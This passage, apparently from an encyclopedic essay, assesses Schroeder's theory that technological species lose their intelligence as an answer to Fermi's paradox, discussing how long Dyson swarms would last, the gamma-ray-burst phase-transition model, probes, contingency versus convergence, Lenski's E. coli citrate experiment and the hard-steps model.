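where *t*<sub>orb</sub> is the orbital period and *F* is the fraction of the star's light that the swarm blocks. For a complete shell at Earth's distance from a star like the Sun, this comes to about two months. The fragments speed up the process so much that the swarm could be rubble within days.

Sensible builders would not choose random orbits, and a well-ordered swarm would survive until something disturbed it, as planets and companion stars would. Their gravity slowly turns tilted circular orbits into elongated ones, which then cross. Lacki estimates that planets like Jupiter and Saturn would disrupt an untended swarm within a few million years at most, and that close pairs of stars could do it in millennia. A swarm would last longest around a solitary star without giant planets. If its objects were far from the star and spaced widely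 enough, it might last for billions of years, but it would block very little light.

Lacki (2026) concludes in *Dust to Dust* that "A Dyson swarm is not a good monument". In a planetary system like ours, an abandoned shell would add at most a few million years to the time its builders were visible. That is enough to matter in the table above, but it is far short of the "vast period" that Ćirković and colleagues assumed, so the main example for their objection no longer supports it.

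The argument from missing traces keeps some force for smaller relics. Ćirković and colleagues pointed out that traces of visitors would be easier to find on the Moon than on Earth, because the Moon has so little erosion, and Lacki thinks that objects there could last for millions of years. He adds that starlight would blow the finest fragments of a broken swarm out into the Galaxy, and that a few grains might land softly enough on the Moon to be recognisable billions of years later. But nobody has searched the lunar soil thoroughly enough for the lack of finds to count against Schroeder.

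The defence covers only part of Schroeder's case. It assumes that the descendants stop looking after the shell, as his argument from crocodiles predicts. But on his argument from mastery, they would keep their machines running by instinct, so they would still steer the shell and it would stay in the sky.

### Catastrophes across the Galaxy

Ćirković and colleagues prefer a different explanation of the silence, which they introduce by discussing mass extinctions. They argue that if adaptationism cannot explain something on Earth, such as which species survive an extinction, it cannot explain it elsewhere in the Milky Way either. They add that other planets may face worse hazards than Earth, citing a study of Mars, which must have received sterilising bursts of radiation from solar flares and exploding stars many times in the last billion years.

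The phase-transition model, which the physicist James Annis proposed in 1999, relies on gamma-ray bursts, enormous explosions that occur when a very massive star collapses or two neutron stars merge. The paper cites a calculation that the collapse of the star Eta Carinae could deposit as much energy in Earth's upper atmosphere as a one-kiloton bomb over every square kilometre of the hemisphere facing the star. Annis suggested that bursts once caused extinctions across much of the Galaxy, too often for complex life to produce intelligence between them. As bursts became rarer, a species would eventually have time to develop technology, protect itself from the next burst and spread. The Galaxy would then change quickly from almost empty to full, much as water freezes once it is cold enough.

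This would remove the puzzle of the older planets. If catastrophes kept setting life back until recently, a lead of 1.8 Gyr would give those planets no advantage, and we would be among the first civilisations. The model also does well on non-exclusivity.

In *Galactic Punctuated Equilibrium*, Ćirković, Vukotić and Dragićević (2009) used the same idea against a well-known argument that intelligence is rare. The physicist Brandon Carter had reasoned that the time intelligence takes to evolve is unrelated to the lifetime of a star, so it would be a strange coincidence if the two were usually similar. Since we appeared about halfway through the Sun's life, he inferred that intelligence normally takes far longer to evolve than a star's lifetime. Ćirković and his co-authors replied that the two times are not independent if catastrophes can restart a planet's "astrobiological clock" and the frequency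 of those catastrophes changes as the Galaxy ages.

The phase-transition model leaves as little room for exceptions as Schroeder's, so bursts would have to be both deadly and almost universal. Humans evolved on Earth despite five great mass extinctions, and Ćirković and colleagues themselves note that the death of the dinosaurs made room for mammals. A burst also irradiates only one side of a planet directly. In 2014, the astrophysicists Tsvi Piran and Raul Jimenez estimated an even chance that a burst had seriously damaged life on Earth in the last 500 million years. They found the danger much greater near the centre of the Galaxy and smaller towards its edge, so planets in the safer outer regions could have produced civilisations early.

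Mass extinctions do not refute the adaptationist solution either. They show that selection does not explain the whole history of life, but Schroeder never needed to claim that it does. His argument requires only that selection fails to preserve intelligence once it is useless, and an asteroid or a gamma-ray burst does not make intelligence useful again between disasters. A disaster could even support his argument by destroying the society that keeps the machines working. Sober's definition of adaptationism also covers most traits in most populations, not all of them, so it allows exceptions.

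The extinctions support a competing explanation, that bursts prevented most civilisations from arising. If that is right, Schroeder's mechanism has fewer civilisations to remove, and we have less reason to believe in it. Both explanations could still be true, since the few species that escaped the bursts might lose their intelligence later.

### Probes, and technology that looks like nature

Schroeder came to think that his idea was not enough. In *The Deepening Paradox* (2011), a post on his website, he wrote that Ćirković and others had not disproved his central contention but had shown that "it's not a show-stopper". His reason was that a civilisation that lasted only briefly could still launch self-reproducing probes, which could go on exploring after the civilisation was gone. He was discussing a paper by Keith Wiley, who had calculated from cautious assumptions that hundreds to billions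 of such probes should be in the Solar System now.

The crocodile argument works against its author when applied to self-reproducing probes, because a probe, like a crocodile, doesn't need a working society. Over time, selection among the copies might produce probes that no longer explored or reported home, but they would still be here.

Corbet (2025), in *A Less Terrifying Universe?*, suggests that technology levels off everywhere not far above ours, so nobody builds Dyson shells. Perhaps nobody sends probes either. Civilisations might fear losing control of them, or might stop exploring because each new system taught them little. Corbet admits that the weakest part of this explanation may be that every civilisation in the Galaxy, or enough of them to halt exploration, must make that choice.

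Schroeder responded to the problem by changing the theory. Adapting Arthur C. Clarke's remark about magic, he proposed that "any sufficiently advanced technology is indistinguishable from Nature". Searches for alien technology rely on detecting waste, such as stray signals and excess heat. If successful civilisations waste nothing, their machines blend into their surroundings, and even probes in the Solar System could escape notice because we do not know what to look for. He called this future the Rewilding. Although he presented it as a refinement of the argument in *Permanence*, it is a different argument, because it explains the missing traces by efficiency instead of natural selection and does not require civilisations to lose their intelligence.

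Thermodynamics limits how well efficiency can hide a society. A society that used all the light of a star would have to give off the same amount of power as heat, however good its machines were. It could radiate at a lower temperature by spreading the heat over a larger surface, but to disappear it would have to use little energy. Schroeder also took the silence as evidence for the Rewilding, provided that life turns out to be common. But an empty Galaxy would look the same, and intelligence could be rare even if life is common.

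In *Post-postbiological evolution?*, Ćirković (2018) argued that, in many scenarios, culture would be reabsorbed into a wider living universe after postbiological evolution, until its products could not be told apart from the natural environment. He thought that this should affect how we search. This end state is similar to the one in the hypothesis he had criticised in 2005, but civilisations reach it through machines and advanced culture instead of by returning to the unaided body. But a civilisation that ends by blending into nature may still be conspicuous beforehand. If the conspicuous stage usually lasts 100 million years, we should see about 20 of the 1,000 civilisations in the earlier example.

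## Whether intelligence is an accident or a regular product of evolution

Schroeder's adaptationist solution assumes that technological species arise often enough that something must remove them from the Galaxy. Several leading evolutionary biologists doubted that such species arise this often. In their last objection, Ćirković and colleagues argue that anyone who shares this doubt cannot consistently accept Schroeder's solution.

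### The contingency argument

The doubt comes from contingency, the dependence of evolution's outcomes on chance events. The palaeontologist George Gaylord Simpson gave the argument its classic form in a 1964 article on the "nonprevalence of humanoids", his term for natural organisms intelligent enough to communicate with us, whatever their anatomy. He multiplied four probabilities: that suitable planets exist, that life arises on them, that this life evolves in a predictable way, and that its evolution leads to humanoids. He thought the first was fair and the last almost negligible. He reasoned that human beings could appear again only on a planet whose history had matched Earth's in all essentials for billions of years. The biologist Ernst Mayr took a similar view in 1993, pointing out that only one of the billions of species on Earth had developed high intelligence.

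Ćirković and colleagues restate the argument by describing evolution as a random walk through morphospace, an imaginary space containing every possible form of organism. If intelligent toolmakers occupy a tiny enough region of this space, evolution will practically never reach that region twice, even across billions of planets.

Stephen Jay Gould gave this idea its best-known image in *Wonderful Life* (1989), a book about the half-billion-year-old fossils of the Burgess Shale in Canada. He imagined rewinding the tape of life and playing it again. He concluded, "I doubt that anything like Homo sapiens would ever evolve again," a line quoted in *Contingency and determinism in evolution* (Blount, Lenski and Losos, 2018), a review of attempts to test the idea. Yet Gould publicly supported searches for extraterrestrial intelligence and defended their budget. He saw no conflict, because a replay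 without humans might still produce some other intelligent animal.

Gould had celebrated the work of Simon Conway Morris and other palaeontologists on the Burgess Shale, but Conway Morris drew the opposite lesson from the history of life. He emphasised convergence, the independent evolution of similar traits in separate lineages. If many routes lead to the same trait, its region of morphospace is effectively larger. Conway Morris (2010), in *Evolution*, pointed out that even bacteria and archaea, two ancient groups of single-celled organisms, evolved rotating flagella independently. Rospars (2010), in *Terrestrial biological evolution and its implication for SETI*, likewise argued that evolution follows laws that may hold everywhere, and extended this view to intelligence.

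Ćirković and colleagues suggest that some form of intelligent life may be inevitable, because intelligence and toolmaking are advantageous in the short and medium term. This is a weaker claim than the one in the subtitle of Conway Morris's 2003 book, *Inevitable Humans in a Lonely Universe*.

### The charge of a double standard

Ćirković, Dragićević and Berić-Bjedov argue that biologists must choose between two positions. Either toolmakers occupy a tiny region of morphospace everywhere, in which case we are alone in the Galaxy, or convergence overcomes contingency at some level of complexity and selection produces toolmaking fairly quickly. They write that accepting convergence on Earth but contingency everywhere else is an attitude "smelling badly of anthropocentrism".

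Convergence makes Fermi's paradox worse, because it leads us to expect more civilisations. Ćirković and colleagues use it to argue against explaining the lack of evidence for them by both the rarity of intelligence and its later loss.

It is hard to find anyone who holds both views. The paper names no such biologist, and Simpson died in 1984, long before Schroeder's novel appeared. The strict adaptationists it mentions, including Edward O. Wilson and William D. Hamilton, thought that high intelligence was likely to evolve from the start. The paper calls this ironic.

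Somebody who did hold both views would not need a double standard either. A believer in contingency thinks intelligence was improbable on Earth too. Its appearance here requires no special rule, because observers can ask about it only on a planet where intelligence has evolved.

Intelligence could also be both rare and short-lived. Suppose that chance produced, on average, ten other civilisations in the Galaxy over the last 5 billion years. If they all stayed visible for ever, the probability of seeing none today would be e<sup>−10</sup>, or about 0.005%. If each was visible for only 10 million years, an average of 0.02 would be visible now, and the probability of seeing none would rise to 98%, mainly because of the loss of intelligence.

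Suppose instead that the average number of other civilisations was 0.1. There would be a 90% chance of a silent sky even if no civilisation ever declined. Reversion would raise that chance to 99.98%, but the silence would already need little explanation. The two claims are therefore compatible, although a strong enough version of the first makes the second unnecessary.

The choice between accident and regular product is also too sharp. Conway Morris's subtitle combines inevitable humans with a lonely universe, and both can be true if life rarely begins. Convergence can also be stronger for some traits than for others. Image-forming eyes evolved perhaps 40 times, which led Mayr to conclude that they were not at all improbable. By contrast, Ćirković wrote in 2009 that evolution on Earth had produced at best a few intelligent species and only one with the technology to search for others. The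 philosopher Wong, in *Evolutionary Contingency as Non-Trivial Objective Probability*, treats contingency as a matter of probability, which allows for such differences of degree.

### Replaying the tape with bacteria

Biologists have since carried out small-scale versions of the experiment that Gould thought impossible to run, most famously with the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*. In 1988, Richard Lenski founded twelve populations from a single clone and kept them in identical flasks, with a little glucose as food. Every day his laboratory moves 1% of each population to fresh medium, and every 500 generations it freezes a sample that can later be revived.

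The medium also contains citrate, which *E. coli* normally cannot use as food when oxygen is present. A mutant that could use it would have a large supply to itself. No such mutant took over in any population for more than 30,000 generations. By generation 31,500, one population had evolved the ability, and its numbers rose several-fold.

Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski considered two explanations in 2008. A single, extremely rare mutation might have been enough, and it could have occurred in any population at any time. Or the final mutation might have been ordinary but useful only after earlier ones had occurred. The researchers revived clones from 16 points in the population's history and let them evolve again, thousands of times in all. If the first explanation was right, early and late clones should have done equally well.

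The Panda's Thumb blog post *Historical contingency in the evolution of E. coli* (2008) quotes the counts from the experiment's original abstract. No cells able to use citrate appeared among 8.4 trillion ancestral cells, or among 9 trillion cells grown from 60 clones of the first 15,000 generations. The ability evolved again only in clones from generation 20,000 onwards, so at least one preparatory mutation must have occurred by then.

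Later work explained the final step and the delay. Blount and others reported in *Genomic analysis of a key innovation in an experimental Escherichia coli population* (2012) that a duplication of DNA had put a silent citrate gene under the control of a switch that works in oxygen. In *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (2018), Leon, D'Alton and colleagues found that using citrate would have slightly benefited the ancestor, but that faster-growing glucose specialists would have outcompeted any such mutant. As the population adapted to glucose, the ability became harmful, until further mutations made it useful again.

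The experiment counts against the paper's assumption that selection will produce toolmaking fairly quickly because it is advantageous. Citrate use was a large advantage once it was well developed, yet after 65,000 generations eleven of the twelve populations still lacked it. But the experiment does not support the idea of a fixed, tiny region of morphospace either, because the chance of reaching the trait changed with the population's history. One success in twelve flasks also does not show that a trait would be rare on a planet, where far more populations have far longer to evolve it.

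Results from the same flasks also suggest why gaining a trait and losing it may follow different rules. Only one population evolved the ability to use citrate, but all twelve lost the ability to feed on the sugar ribose, through similar deletions of DNA. Many different mutations can break a complicated trait, while building one may require particular mutations in a particular order. A biologist could therefore combine contingency about the origin of intelligence with adaptationism about its survival, holding that on every planet it arises by a rare accident and predictably disappears.

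Selection can also erase some effects of history. In another experiment, researchers took bacteria from the twelve populations after 2,000 generations and gave them maltose in place of glucose. Their fitness on the new sugar differed widely at first but became similar within 1,000 generations. Blount and colleagues surveyed 51 laboratory studies on 17 species, along with comparisons from nature, and concluded that evolution is surprisingly repeatable among close relatives but less so among lineages that separated long ago. For example, woodpeckers and the aye-aye, a lemur, both dig grubs out of dead wood, but the woodpecker uses its beak and the aye-aye uses a long finger.

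Anyone who infers alien intelligence from convergence on Earth faces a problem, because all the known examples of convergence come from organisms that share a common ancestor and much of their biochemistry. Life that began separately on another planet would share no ancestry with us, so it might converge with us less often.

### Whether the steps to intelligence were hard

Unlike the experiments, which cover decades, the hard-steps model covers the whole history of life. It comes from Brandon Carter's 1983 argument that intelligence is rare, in which he proposed that our evolution had to pass through a few improbable stages. In *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007), he described a hard step as one that is "against the odds within the allowed time".

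If each of *n* such steps has a small, constant chance of happening per year, and they must happen in order, the probability of completing them all by time *t* is roughly proportional to *t*<sup>*n*</sup>. On most planets, the steps are never all completed. Where they are, the last step comes on average *n*/(*n* + 1) of the way through the habitable period, which is halfway for one step, 75% for three and 83% for five. Carter assumed that Earth would stay habitable for another 5 billion years or so, which would put us about halfway through, so he proposed only one or two steps. More recent models give the biosphere another 1 to 1.9 billion years, which would mean we arrived 70 to 80% of the way through. That fits more steps than Carter proposed.

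Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, examined the five most popular candidates for hard steps: the origin of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, cells with a nucleus, multicellular animals, and *Homo sapiens*. They are 0.84 Gyr apart on average, and the gaps are similar enough to fit the model, which predicts roughly even spacing. The main reason for thinking these steps improbable is that each seems to have happened only once, but Mills and colleagues give two other explanations for that.

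An evolutionary event may look unique because earlier or parallel cases died out without leaving a trace. The chloroplasts of plants descend from a bacterium that another cell captured more than a billion years ago, and biologists long treated this as a unique event. But an amoeba called *Paulinella* captured a different photosynthetic bacterium about 100 million years ago. Only three species that carry this second bacterium are known, against more than 500,000 species of land plants. If *Paulinella* had died out in the remote past, we would probably never have learned of it.

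The other explanation is that the first lineage to make an innovation prevents others from repeating it, by occupying the available habitats or changing the environment. Humans may have done this to the Neanderthals. But competition from humans cannot explain why no technological species came before us. Mills and colleagues suggest that we arrived late because Earth's atmosphere became suitable only late in the planet's history. People cannot live permanently with less than about 53 to 59% of today's oxygen level, and open fires need nearly 88%. Oxygen reached such levels reliably only about 400 million years ago, after 91% of Earth's history had passed.

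Mills and colleagues do not claim to have refuted the hard-steps model, and oxygen does not explain the whole delay, since animals lived in breathable air for almost 400 million years before humans built a radio telescope. But other planets are, on average, older than Earth by much more than that. If they gained oxygen at a similar age and nothing else held life back, many could have produced technology before Earth did.

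That would favour the convergent side of the paper's choice and give Schroeder's mechanism many cases to apply to. His theory could also explain why technology looks unique on Earth, since an earlier species might have developed it and then reverted. Mills and colleagues note that the remains of an industrial civilisation from the distant past could be absent or hard to tell from natural deposits, though there is no evidence that one existed.

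### Minds and technology

Much of the disagreement depends on which traits are supposed to evolve independently in different lineages. Crows use tools, wolves follow another animal's gaze, and octopuses solve problems, although their last common ancestor with us was probably a tiny worm. Mills and colleagues conclude that most of the abilities behind human technology exist in other species to a lesser degree. No other living species has combined these abilities to create an industry.

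The philosopher Russell Powell, one of the three reviewers of *The Great Silence*, examined this difference in his 2020 book *Contingency and Convergence*. He argued that many examples of convergence used against Gould are weak because the lineages involved inherited the same developmental machinery. Minds are a better example because vertebrates, arthropods and cephalopods, the group that includes octopuses, separately evolved brains that combine information from the senses and guide flexible behaviour. If that pattern holds elsewhere, minds may be common on planets with animals, but it does not follow that technology is common too. A biologist facing the paper's choice can therefore accept convergence for intelligence in the broad sense and contingency for the kind we could detect.

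Ćirković returned to Simpson's argument in 2014. He thought its weakest premise was that intelligent beings must fall within the same small region of morphospace as humanoids, since we need only detect another civilisation, not converse with it. He also suggested that brains had been growing faster relative to bodies before the mass extinction 251 million years ago than after it, so without the extinction a very different animal might have become intelligent sooner. Rospars, by contrast, cites an acceleration in brain growth as evidence for laws of evolution. Both arguments concern larger brains, which do not necessarily lead to technology.

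The 2014 article also weakens the charge of a double standard. Ćirković wrote that if intelligence is only slightly useful, or harmful, it will be short-lived and will occupy a negligible part of morphospace. Its low value to the organism would then make it both rare and brief. He also described a version of the contingency argument from Stanisław Lem's novel *Fiasco*, in which civilisations are detectable only during a short "window of contact", before they start redesigning their own intelligence. He thought this version had advantages over Simpson's because it allows intelligent species to keep evolving, but he considered neither version decisive.
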